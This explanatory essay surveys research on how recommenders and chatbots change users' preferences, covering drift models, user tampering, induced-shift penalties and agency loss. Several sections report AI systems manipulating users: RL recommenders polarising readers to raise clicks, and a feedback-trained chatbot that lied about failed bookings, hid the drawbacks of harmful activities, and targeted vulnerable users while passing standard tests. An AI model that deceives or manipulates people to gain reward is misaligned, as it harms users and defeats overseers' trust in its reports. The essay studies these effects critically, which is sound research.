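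Another weakness is that the person's actual probability of liking something depends on the system's score, regardless of their earlier tastes. If the system mistakenly gives bullfighting videos a score of 0.5 for Maya, who loathes them, the equation gives her a 79% chance of liking them. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) similarly criticize letting the system's estimate influence the person directly, when in reality it can do so only through what the system shows.

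### Preferences that change direction

Dean and Morgenstern make the person respond to the items themselves. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022), a person's taste is an arrow that can turn but cannot get longer, so interest can never grow without limit. Each item is also an arrow. The person's affinity for an item is 1 if the two arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. When the system shows an item:

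new taste = old taste + η × affinity × item, shortened or lengthened back to the original length

The number η is the person's sensitivity. The person's taste turns towards an item they like and away from one they dislike. Earlier researchers used this rule, called biased assimilation, to explain how people who all see the same content can split into two opposed groups.

If the system shows the same item every time and η is constant, each showing divides the tangent of the angle between taste and item by 1 + η. Suppose η is 0.1 and Maya's taste starts at 80 degrees to folk music, an affinity of 0.17. The angle falls to 65 degrees after ten folk songs, 40 after twenty, and 3 after fifty, when her affinity is above 0.99. A friend who starts at 100 degrees, with an affinity of −0.17, turns the other way and ends up with an affinity below −0.99, so two people who were both nearly indifferent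 to folk now have opposite tastes in it.

Dean and Morgenstern then consider a recommender that gives each person the available item closest to their taste. Everyone near a given item ends up with the same taste, a local loss of variety that they call mode collapse. The population as a whole may still contain as many tastes as there are items in use. In this model, preference drift produces both narrowing and a kind of homogenisation without anyone's interest having to become infinite.

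They also looked for a way to recommend things without changing the person's taste. Always showing the closest item fails, because taste moves steadily towards it. Choosing at random among items on different sides of the person's taste can succeed, because the pulls cancel out on average. This method requires that suitable items exist, that the person's sensitivity declines over time, and that the system knows their initial taste, which it may be able to estimate from their reactions.

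The items also mustn't be too far apart. If the system picks two items equally often, each 30 degrees from Maya's taste on opposite sides, her taste stays near the middle. If each is 60 degrees away, she likes both at first, but the middle is unstable. A chance run of one item makes her like it more and the other less, and she ends up strongly liking one and strongly disliking the other.

### Models in which repetition bores people

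All of these models share the assumption that seeing something you like makes you like it more. Anyone who has heard a favourite song ten times in a day knows that the opposite also happens. Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, built a model around that experience:

satiation now = g × (previous satiation, plus 1 if the item has just played)

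enjoyment = base value − λ × satiation

The number g, between 0 and 1, is the share of satiation that remains from one step to the next, and λ measures how much satiation reduces enjoyment. A song with a base value of 10, a g of 0.5 and a λ of 4 brings enjoyment of 10, then 8, 7 and 6.5 when played repeatedly, approaching 6. If the person listens to something else, enjoyment climbs back towards 10.

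If the system has three songs with these same values and always plays the one the person would enjoy most at that moment, it rotates through all three, because a song that has just played is less enjoyable than the other two. In the long run, each play brings an enjoyment of about 9.4. Leqi and colleagues prove that no other order gives a higher total when the items are identical. Always picking the current favourite narrowed people's interests in Jiang and colleagues' simulation, but in this model it leads the system to play the whole catalogue.

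However, boredom protects variety only among items of similar appeal. If the person's favourite has a base value of 10 and every other item is worth less than 6, the system will play the favourite forever, because the person still values it more than the alternatives even when most bored with it. The model also keeps base values fixed, so it describes passing fatigue rather than preference drift.

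People can also respond to unwelcome recommendations by clicking less. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) simulates a person whose own opinion is −1 and who repeatedly receives content at +1. If the person consumes less as their opinion moves, the drift stops, and the platform earns less than it would if they kept clicking at the same rate. Mollabagher (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, adds the influence of other people in a social network. A person who clicks less and less has a smaller expected drift than one who clicks at a fixed rate, provided everyone else stays passive. In the long run, the recommendations no longer directly affect that person's opinion.

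### Three effects from psychology

Curmei and colleagues argue that a model of changing preferences should start from an effect that psychologists have observed. They put three such effects into equations.

Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In one experiment, people repeatedly saw pictures of fictitious products, and each further exposure to a product's shape raised its rating by an average of 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the pictures drew attention to how unfamiliar the products were, the rise was only 0.03 points. In the equation for this effect, each showing moves the person's preference vector a fixed fraction of the way towards the item.

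Hedonic adaptation is the return of satisfaction to a baseline. In one study, listeners rated their happiness with a song 15 points lower on a 100-point scale after a minute than after ten seconds. In the model, each step moves the vector a fixed fraction of the way back to the baseline, whatever the system shows.

Operant conditioning is learning from rewards. In Curmei and colleagues' model of it, people move towards content that was better than they expected and away from content that was worse. When a recommender repeats a successful item, the person's expectations rise until the item no longer exceeds them. A slight disappointment then starts a decline in interest that leaves the person bored and with only weak preferences, until another item happens to surprise them. Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for such cycles, and they consider this a weakness of their equation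 unless platform data show that the cycles occur.

They prove that any mixture of the three effects keeps preferences within bounds, and they criticise Jiang and colleagues for predicting unlimited interest, which no real person has. This criticism only partly applies, because Jiang and colleagues show that their theorems also hold on a scale with ends, such as a probability from 0 to 1. Degenerate interest then approaches one of the ends, so their model still predicts that strong interests keep moving towards an extreme.

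For one repeated item, the mere-exposure equation is the linear equation with a negative k. If each showing moves the person a tenth of the way towards an item whose vector has a squared length of 0.5, then k is −0.1 and b is 0.05. Interest rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and stays there, as in the right-hand column of the table. So in its simplest form, people's tendency to like what they keep seeing makes interest grow to a ceiling, even though it seems to justify runaway growth.

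The sign of k determines whether interest in one item grows without limit. Even when it doesn't, the person's interests as a whole can narrow, depending partly on how the recommender picks items. In Curmei and colleagues' simulations of mere exposure, a recommender that always chose the item with the highest predicted rating drew the person's preferences to a single item and kept them there. When the recommender followed predicted ratings less strictly, preferences moved among the items, and consumption could remain varied.

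### Whether the narrowing is an assumption

A fair criticism is that these models produce narrowing because their designers built it into the person's response. Interest diverges when k is positive and settles when it is negative. Similarly, the same recommendation rule repeats content when people are modelled as enjoying repetition and rotates it when they are modelled as tiring of it. Dean and colleagues reviewed models of this kind and found that preferences move towards the recommended content in many and away from it in others. They also found that researchers mostly use the models to predict harms or design remedies, and seldom to measure how people respond.

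The objection holds against citing the theorems as evidence that recommenders narrow people's interests, but it is weaker against some of the particular results. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, the recommender picked out the self-reinforcing items from a mixed catalogue, even though the person responded to about half the items in the opposite way. Nobody had assumed that it would. In Kalimeris and colleagues' model, the feedback persists however small γ is, which is not obvious in advance either. These results show what follows if people respond to recommendations in a given way, which makes it worth finding out how they actually respond.

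Laboratory research suggests that the answer changes with repetition. In *Ex2Vec*, Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2023) of the streaming service Deezer explain that interest tends to rise over the first exposures, peak and then decline, and they build this curve into a model of repeat listening. *Headlines win elections*, a study of exposure to fictitious news media, notes that mere exposure effects are reliable at about ten presentations but can reverse for some kinds of stimuli, especially at 30 or more. A single k can't represent such a curve. The model would need something like a response that reinforces interest at first and reduces it later.

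When people are asked for ratings may also matter. Experiments that find growing liking typically show people the material first and ask for ratings afterwards, whereas experiments that find fatigue ask for a judgement at every showing. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* suggests this difference as one reason the findings disagree. A feed collects a response to each item as it appears, which is closer to the experiments that find fatigue. However, a feed rarely repeats the same video thirty times and instead shows thirty different videos on one subject, so results for a single repeated picture may not carry over.

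### Attempts to estimate the response

Jiang and colleagues tested their models on MovieLens ratings, in which Nguyen and colleagues had found in 2014 that the films people received and engaged with became less varied over time. The result was inconclusive because, according to the conference version of their paper, it depended on which measure they used as a stand-in for interest, which cannot be observed directly. Curmei and colleagues did not test their models on platform data, and they don't claim that the equations would fit.

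*A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (2023) directly tested the assumption at the other extreme, that preferences stay fixed. It collected ratings from people as they received sequences of recommendations, and concluded that fixed preferences are an oversimplification. Light and heavy users also changed in different ways, so a single k for everybody would describe them poorly.

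The more recent *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past* (2026) models how a person's past choices influence the next one, and applies the model to 20 million existing ratings from MovieLens. The model treats each rated film as a choice between two groups of genres, learns from each user's 11th to 15th choices, and predicts the 16th to 20th. A fairly simple version may be enough to capture the essential structure of the data. But a person can rate ten films in one sitting, years after watching them, so the order of ratings is an uncertain guide to how watching one film affected the wish to watch another. Ten choices are also very few for telling a runaway interest from one that settles. In the table above, the two have the same value after 15 showings, and the one that settles is ahead until then.

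Collecting more viewing histories would not show whether watching something changes a person's taste or only reflects it. Suppose Maya watches five thrillers and then a sixth. The first five may have given her a taste for thrillers, or she may have had it all along. A model that infers taste from viewing history, like the one Zielnicki and colleagues fitted to Netflix data, can predict the sixth thriller well in both cases, because someone who has watched many thrillers probably likes them, whether or not watching them created the taste. To estimate k, researchers would need to vary what people see independently of what they already like.

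*SimUSER* (2025) uses language models to simulate users. In one experiment, 50 of these agents scrolled through recommendations that contained only action and horror films, then rated 500 randomly chosen films. The agents tended to give higher ratings to the genres they had seen most, particularly after more than 20 pages, and lower ratings to very different genres. This matches the mere exposure effect, but a language model may have learned the pattern from text about people, so the result is weak evidence about how people respond.

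When real people's behaviour changes after a period of exposure, their tastes may have changed, or the system may have learned more about the tastes they already had. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign involving celebrity content. The campaign raised the share of celebrity content in users' recommendations by an estimated 1.13% and 1.71%, in relative terms, in the two groups with moderate exposure beforehand. The effect was close to zero among users who were already being shown a lot of it. If the campaign had simply reminded people of celebrity content, it would probably have affected everyone in much the same way. The pattern fits better with a system that used the campaign to learn which people liked celebrity content and then gave them more of it. An analyst who saw only the users'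 behaviour could mistake this change for preference drift and estimate a positive k, even if nobody's tastes had changed.

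## Whether a recommender gains by changing what people want

A recommender may score higher by changing people's tastes, because some tastes are easier to satisfy or predict than others. Whether it will change them depends largely on how far into the future its reward extends.

Engineers increasingly train recommenders by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward, usually engagement in a recommender's case, as possible over a series of steps. The horizon is the number of steps that count, and a system with a horizon of one is called myopic.

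### A two-evening example

In this invented example, an app shows Maya one video on each of two evenings and earns a point for each click. She has a 0.5 chance of clicking on a cookery video and a 0.3 chance of clicking on celebrity gossip. But seeing gossip on the first evening, whether or not she clicks, makes her curious about the people in it and raises her chance of clicking on gossip the next evening to 0.8.

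| First evening, second evening | Expected clicks |
|---|---|
| Cookery, cookery | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Cookery, gossip | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 |
| Gossip, cookery | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 |
| Gossip, gossip | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 |

A myopic recommender, which maximizes each evening's clicks separately, shows cookery both times. One that maximizes total clicks over both evenings shows gossip both times, because it loses 0.2 clicks on the first evening but gains 0.3 on the second. It can learn to do this without a theory of Maya's curiosity, by trying different sequences on enough people like her and keeping the one that scores best. The score has no term for the change in Maya, so whether she would welcome that change doesn't affect what the recommender shows her.

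A recommender that plans over a longer period can gain from more kinds of influence. If Maya's first chance of clicking on gossip were only 0.1, changing her taste would bring fewer expected clicks over two evenings (0.9 against 1.0) but more over three (1.7 against 1.5).

A myopic recommender can change her too. If her chance of clicking on gossip started at 0.55, it would show gossip because gossip was the best choice that evening, and her taste would change just as much. But it would have made the same choice if her tastes had been fixed.

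### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that keeping a recommender myopic is harder than it sounds. They define auto-induced distributional shift as a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. A system that predicts clicks can become more accurate by learning more about its users, or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. They call an incentive hidden if the system does not act on it.

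They tested for hidden incentives with a game in which an agent either cooperates with its future self or defects. Defecting gains the agent half a point now but loses it a full point in the next round. Cooperating therefore gives up some reward now for more later, like showing Maya gossip on the first evening. An agent that counts only the present round should always defect, and agents with ordinary learning algorithms did.

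Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of an agent at once and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With large populations, the agents often cooperated, even though the rewards were unchanged and each copy still learned only from the present round. Copies that happened to cooperate scored higher when they were compared, so they survived. A myopic version of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth, also learned this unwanted behavior without population-based training, cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The agent usually repeated its last action, so cooperating tended to coincide with the reward for having cooperated before.

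They also simulated a news site where putting a topic at the top of the page raised readers' interest in it, and readers who liked the top story came back more often. With population-based training, the recommender's predictions improved faster, but readers' interests drifted faster and further. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused more drift than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%. Because the simulation was built to make interests drift, the finding is that the training method increased the drift.

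One remedy was to keep moving the copies between separate environments, so that none benefited from its own investments. This largely worked in the games but not on the news site. A company may create a similar problem if it tries several myopic recommenders and keeps whichever has the best figures after three months, because this selects for effects that none of them was designed to produce.

### User tampering

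*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses the term "user tampering" for influencing a user's opinions as part of a policy to maximise long-term engagement. By the paper's test, a system tampers if it makes any recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. The recommender with a horizon of two therefore tampers with Maya when it opens with gossip at 0.3, but the myopic recommender that shows her gossip at 0.55 does not.

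In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and earns a point per click. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and 10% for each of the others. A moderate left-wing user starts at 30% for left-wing, 25% for centrist and 10% for right-wing articles. Two right-wing users mirror these, and a fifth user is a centrist. When a partisan user sees an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on their own side's articles rises, up to a limit of 75%. They based this rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation.

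The recommender's only inputs are how many articles it has recommended from each source and how many of them the user clicked on. It learns by Q-learning, in a simple form that provably converges on the best policy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their response to left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. It spent the second half on left-wing articles, which they clicked on more than before. With right-wing users, it followed the same pattern with left and right swapped. The centrist user's preferences didn't change in response to recommendations, and the recommender mostly showed that user centrist articles. The same three phases appeared with partisan users who were not part of its training.

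Kasirzadeh and Evans compared this with a simple recommender that picked sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever had the best click rate. The simple recommender reached a similar total, so tampering was hardly necessary, yet training kept converging on tampering. The comparison is imperfect because the random picks include some articles from the opposing side, which polarise users a little by accident.

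The strategy depends on the polarisation rule, so the simulation can't show whether real feeds use it. But even without a model of the users' opinions, the algorithm found a way to gain by changing them.

### Estimating and penalising a shift

A platform that wants to avoid such influence needs to know what a recommender will do to people before releasing it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to estimate this from ordinary logs:

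1. Train a neural network to estimate a user's preferences from the lists they have seen and the choices they made. Since nobody can observe preferences directly, the network learns by predicting the next choice, using an assumed rule that links preferences to choices.
2. Let the new recommender produce a list, and use the network to simulate what the user would choose from it.
3. Add that choice to the user's history and repeat, to trace how preferences would change over time.

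The platform then needs a standard for an acceptable change. Carroll and colleagues use two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences, which treats any change as suspect. The other is the preferences the user would develop if the recommendations were random, as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. They add both to the usual objective, with equal weight:

score = value to the user now + value to the initial user + value to the user after random recommendations

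If a recommender turned Maya into a gossip fan, gossip would score well on the first term, badly on the second, and probably badly on the third.

They tested the method on simulated people whose preferences are directions on a circle. These people tend to adopt preferences that suit what they expect to see. People whose preferences lie in two regions of the circle choose more predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving their preferences there. The long-horizon recommender drove people's preferences into one region, and the myopic one did the same to a lesser degree. With random recommendations, preferences drifted the other way.

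The table shows the value of what people chose, as judged by each set of preferences.

| Judged by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender produced the most engagement, but the items it recommended had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. The penalty largely fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe that loss as slight, but few platforms would agree.

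Those results assume that the designer knows exactly how people respond. When the recommenders trained on the learned network instead, the one with the penalty still had a much higher combined score, 15.52 against 3.36. However, the network estimated the unpenalised recommender's score at 7.17, more than twice its true value. A platform relying on such estimates could rank its recommenders correctly and still badly underestimate the harm done by the worst one.

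Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that the recommender would gain by changing preferences. The random baseline is also not fully neutral, since random recommendations still pushed interests to extremes in the model by Jiang and colleagues.

### Which self should judge

Any penalty of this kind assumes an answer to which of a person's preferences count when the system can change them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the difficulty with Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. At first, Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Once he believes in them, he rates being shown them at +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total turns positive at the third showing. No policy is best for both the original and the converted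 Bob, because the original Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he became a believer, and the converted Bob would want it always to show them, even if he stopped believing.

The second example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his present ambition will encourage him to write poetry, and so turn him into someone who wishes it hadn't.

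Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgement counts.

| Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Converting Bob pays, given at least three steps |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so converting Bob pays even in one step |
| The person at the start | Early preferences become locked in, and Derek still ends up a poet |
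| The person as they would have become without the system | The system can't help anyone improve on that, and Derek may still end up a poet |
| The person at each moment, but the system must not alter how preferences evolve | Doing nothing is often the only option left |
| The person at each moment, looking one step ahead | Clickbait pays, and the system is less capable |
| One version of the person, chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose, and serving that version can still change the person into another |
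| Every version the person could become | Doing nothing is often the only option left |

The last objective allows a policy only if every possible version of the person would consider it at least as good as having no system. This permits influence that all versions accept, but the two versions of Bob don't agree on any, so the system must not influence him.

Long-horizon recommenders come closest to the first objective. Carroll and colleagues liken the second to the usual way of training language models, in which people compare finished answers. If only people's final judgment counts, a system can gain by persuading them, for example through flattery.

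Changing how far ahead a recommender plans doesn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases where preferences change once and irreversibly, a recommender with a long enough horizon always gains by influencing the user if the changed user gives higher average ratings than the original ever would. A longer horizon may discourage clickbait, though, which a myopic recommender will use because it gets a click now and only reduces trust later. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

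### Tastes people want to acquire

Bob's numbers could also describe a welcome change. Suppose Maya finds her first opera excruciating (−100) and loves every later one (+100). Carroll and colleagues point out that changing an example's story while keeping its mathematics the same can make the influence look desirable. A rule that uses only the numbers and protects Bob from conspiracy theories will also keep Maya away from opera.

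People often want their preferences to change, and some pay teachers and therapists to help. A system that preserves their present preferences can hinder this. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose goals are fixed by what the user wants at the start. If the user endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at that point, the chatbot will encourage them, even if the user would otherwise have come to question them. Kasirzadeh and Evans similarly object to scoring a recommender against a fixed model of the user's tastes, because someone who developed an interest in politics on their own would still be shown very little political content.

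Some designers openly aim at lasting changes in behaviour. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning recommender based on the hypothesis that recommendations add to long-term satisfaction by forming "item-level listening habits". One model predicts whether a listener will briefly try an item, and another predicts how strong their habit of returning to it will be. The approach would reward habits that listeners would rather not have as well as those they may be glad to have, such as listening to a regular podcast.

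Krueger and colleagues therefore distinguish between removing a system's incentive to change preferences and giving it an incentive to preserve them. They think removing the incentive is often better, because it leaves room for people to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence. The aim is sensible, but their remedy failed on the simulated news site.

Another approach is to ask people which changes they want. Maya might say in advance that she would like to learn to enjoy opera and would hate to become a gossip fan. Frankfurt calls these second-order desires. In the formal model by Carroll and colleagues, a person can rate what the system does but can't directly rate a change in their own preferences. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding such ratings, which would distinguish Maya's opera from Bob's conspiracy theories, provided people have a view beforehand. Approval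 afterwards is much weaker evidence, because Bob also approves of his change once it has happened.

People can also act on such wishes without the system's help. Under some conditions, users in Mollabagher's model who cut back on clicking are better off in both the short and the long run, even though they consume less. The simulated users in the tampering experiment could not protect themselves in this way.

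### Language models trained on users' reactions

Companies can train a chatbot directly on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the possible effects by repeatedly retraining Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, on ratings from other language models playing users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot's booking tool returned an error, and users gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted this. It learned to lie and say the booking had gone through. When Williams and colleagues filtered out conversations that another model judged harmful, the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

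A different setting comes closer to user tampering. Simulated users asked a chatbot whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to try the harmful activity. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic.

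They also ran a therapy setting in which only 2% of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no worse than before training. Extending the horizon to as many as ten steps didn't clearly increase harmful behaviour, but training at that length was unstable, so a better training method might give a different result.

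Meta has tried a milder version with real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart emoji, and added its predictions to the chatbot's reward. In a live randomised test, a small weight on hearts raised their frequency by 9.7%, and a larger weight by 28%. The chatbot became more "positive and bubbly", but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Too much weight on hearts could also produce repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward depended on the likely reaction to each reply, so it favoured replies that pleased users as they already were. The test did not measure whether users' wants changed.

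The team behind another chatbot decided not to use such signals as a direct training target. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and often skipped it when the chatbot asked a clarifying question. A model that predicted these reactions therefore gave higher scores to flattery and long answers. The team used its scores only as an additional factor in ranking candidate replies.

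On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It began withdrawing the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had weakened its main reward signal. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This change should discourage flattery that users get tired of but, as in Maya's two evenings, it could also increase the reward for changing what satisfies them.

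Users may like being influenced at the time. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for exchanges that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases of the most common kind, false beliefs, made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such effects received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some people who sent messages Claude had drafted later expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Training on those ratings could therefore reward influence that people come to regret. The data don't show that this has happened, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings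 may reflect a lasting human wish to defer.

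## Simulated loss of options under an AI adviser

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that an AI adviser would leave people with fewer options even if it understood exactly what they wanted and honestly tried to help. They call such a system intent-aligned because people would judge its actions consistent with their own intentions. The adviser in their simulations has no aims of its own, yet the person it advises goes from choosing among four actions to choosing only one.

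### How helpful advice could reduce agency

Intent alignment uses people's judgement as the standard for an AI system's behaviour. Mitelut and colleagues object that this ignores how biology, other people and the AI system itself influence that judgement. Suppose an AI adviser helps Maya plan her weekends, and each suggestion makes her slightly fonder of the activity suggested. The next suggestion reflects her changed preferences and changes them again. She may approve of every step and still end up with much less variety in her weekends than she would once have wanted.

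Mitelut and colleagues define agency as the ability to select future goals that serve one's well-being, free from domination by others and with the means to achieve them. Someone can lose agency in this sense and still feel in control. The researchers argue that evolution gave people the feeling of control as a proxy for actual control, and that the feeling could become inaccurate when an AI system is good at influencing intentions.

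They also expect trade-offs to reduce agency. A system that learns human values will learn that people value their agency, but only as one value among many. In a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, Mitelut predicts that such a system would gradually give up some objectives for others that are easier to satisfy, and that the range of options would shrink as it did so.

A reader of that summary objected that wanting several good options is itself a typical human value, so an AI system that learned human values properly would protect it. The reply was that agency needs priority over other values, because human values are flexible and biology sets no firm limit on how much they can change. This is a fair answer if a system keeps relearning values it has helped change, since the wish for options could fade along with the others. But it gives no reason to expect that wish to fade faster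 than other values.

The summary calls the loss of agency "guaranteed". *Position* (2024), a later paper by Mitelut and colleagues, proposes only that long-term agency "may need to be separated and explicitly optimized for".

### Scoring an action by the goals it leaves

Their formal proposal is to add up what each of a person's available goals contributes to their agency:

agency = Σᵢ f(gᵢ)

Here gᵢ is a goal, and f(gᵢ) is its contribution. The system predicts the contributions after a possible action and adds them up again. A plain sum would let a gain in one goal hide a loss in another, so Mitelut and colleagues multiply each contribution by a factor U:

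penalised agency = Σᵢ Uᵢ × f(gᵢ after the action)

U is 1 if the goal contributes at least as much as before. Otherwise, it is a number ζ that the designer chooses, which can be as low as minus infinity. The system then looks for the best combination of reward and agency:

score = reward + penalised agency of everyone affected

(The formula in Mitelut's summary selects the action with the lowest score, but the surrounding text describes maximising reward and preserving agency, so the highest must be meant.)

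Suppose Maya has three goals. An app can leave them alone, encourage her to cook more and play the piano less, or encourage her to cook so much that she gives up the piano.

| | Leave alone | Less piano | No piano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Piano | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Friends | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Plain sum | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Penalised sum, ζ = 0.5 | 10 | 9.5 | 9 |
| Penalised sum, ζ = −1 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

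The plain sum is the same whether the app leaves Maya alone or encourages her to play less. With ζ at 0.5, encouraging her to play less scores 0.5 lower, but the app would still do it for any reward above 0.5. Mitelut and colleagues describe agency as an objective that doesn't compete with reward, but adding the two makes them compete, because a large enough reward outweighs any finite penalty.

The bottom row shows a mistake in the formula. When ζ is negative, giving up the piano scores better than playing it less, because the formula multiplies the penalty by what is left of the goal, which is zero once the person gives up. Multiplying the penalty by the amount lost would fix this.

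An infinite penalty has a different problem because it rules out any action that sets back any goal. It would rule out taking a job in Leeds, for example, if that made it harder to see friends in Bristol. When the sum includes everyone's goals, one person's small loss would block an action that helps thousands. Like Carroll and colleagues' strictest objective, an infinite penalty would often leave the system with no permitted action.

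The formula also depends on f, which nobody knows how to calculate. Mitelut's summary acknowledges that even describing agency is an unsolved problem. The simulations use a much simpler measure, namely which actions the person still chooses.

### Four actions of equal worth

In the first simulation, a learning algorithm observes four actions that yield different rewards with different probabilities. Each action's average reward is 1, so none is better than the others in the long run. The table shows how often the algorithm ranked each action best over 10,000 steps. It also shows how often each action's estimated value should be above 1, which helps explain the ranking.

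| Payout | Chance of payout | Estimate above 1 | Ranked best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | never | 23% |
| 4 | 25% | about 48% | 28% |
| 10 | 10% | about 45% | 31% |
| 100 | 1% | about 20% | 18% |

The algorithm has a learning rate of 0.1. In the standard form of such a rule, each result moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest payout:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (payout − old estimate)

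A payout of 100 therefore raises a low estimate to about 10. Each step without a payout then reduces the estimate by a tenth, so it stays above 1 for 22 steps. Since the action pays out only about once in 100 steps, its estimate is near zero most of the time.

The action that always gives a reward of 1 has a steady estimate of 1, so it ranks best only when the other three estimates are all below 1. If the algorithm receives a result for every action at every step, the probability of this is roughly 0.52 × 0.55 × 0.80, or 23%, which matches the simulation. The action that can give 10 ranks best more often than the one that can give 4 because its estimate tends to be higher when it exceeds 1, even though it exceeds 1 slightly less often.

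The ranking at any moment thus reflects recent luck. An adviser that used it would recommend the action that yields 10 most often, even though the person would do equally well with any of the four.

### An adviser that adds a small push

In the second simulation, the values of the actions drift at random to represent gradual changes in a person's life. All four actions stay in use.

The third simulation adds an adviser that samples the actions, works out which is best and suggests it. The suggestion also raises that action's value by 1/200 of the random influence. Over 10,000 steps, one action became more and more likely to be chosen, until it was practically the only one left. According to Mitelut's summary, that action's value rose considerably, and total reward was much larger than without the adviser.

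Mitelut and colleagues then tried an adviser that never updates what it knows about the person, much like a recommender judged by people's initial preferences. This only partly prevented the loss of options, and Mitelut summarizes the results as similar to those with the ordinary adviser. This makes sense, because an adviser that keeps suggesting the action that looked best at the start will keep raising that action's value, even when its information is out of date.

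A hard limit on how far values could change preserved more options. If two values can each move by at most 1 in either direction, the gap between them can grow by at most 2. But such a limit would also block welcome changes, such as Maya coming to love opera.

### Whether 10,000 steps are enough

Even a push this small eventually outweighs the random drift. Random steps partly cancel out, so their total grows with the square root of time, while the total effect of a constant push grows in proportion to time. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of when the push's effect becomes larger than the drift.

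Suppose each random step is equally likely to fall anywhere between −A and A. After T steps, the typical size of the random change (its standard deviation) is A√(T/3). A push of A/200 at every step adds up to AT/200. The two are equal when T is about 13,300, which is longer than the simulation. After 10,000 steps, the push has added 50A, while the random change is typically about 58A.

Even 50A is an upper limit, reached only if the adviser suggests the same action every time. At first, its suggestions are spread among all four actions. If they stayed in the proportions of the first simulation, the action suggested most often would gain only 6.5A on the one suggested least often.

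The one advantage of the adviser's push is that it goes to whichever action is ahead. In a simple case, there are only two actions, they have equal starting values, and the adviser always recognises and suggests the leader. Standard results for random walks give the average lead at various times and the chance that a lead as large as the one with the push would ever disappear.

| Steps | Average lead, random drift only | Average lead with the push | Chance that the lead ever disappears |
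|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21A | 23A | 71% |
| 10,000 | 65A | 94A | 24% |
| 100,000 | 206A | 566A | 0.02% |

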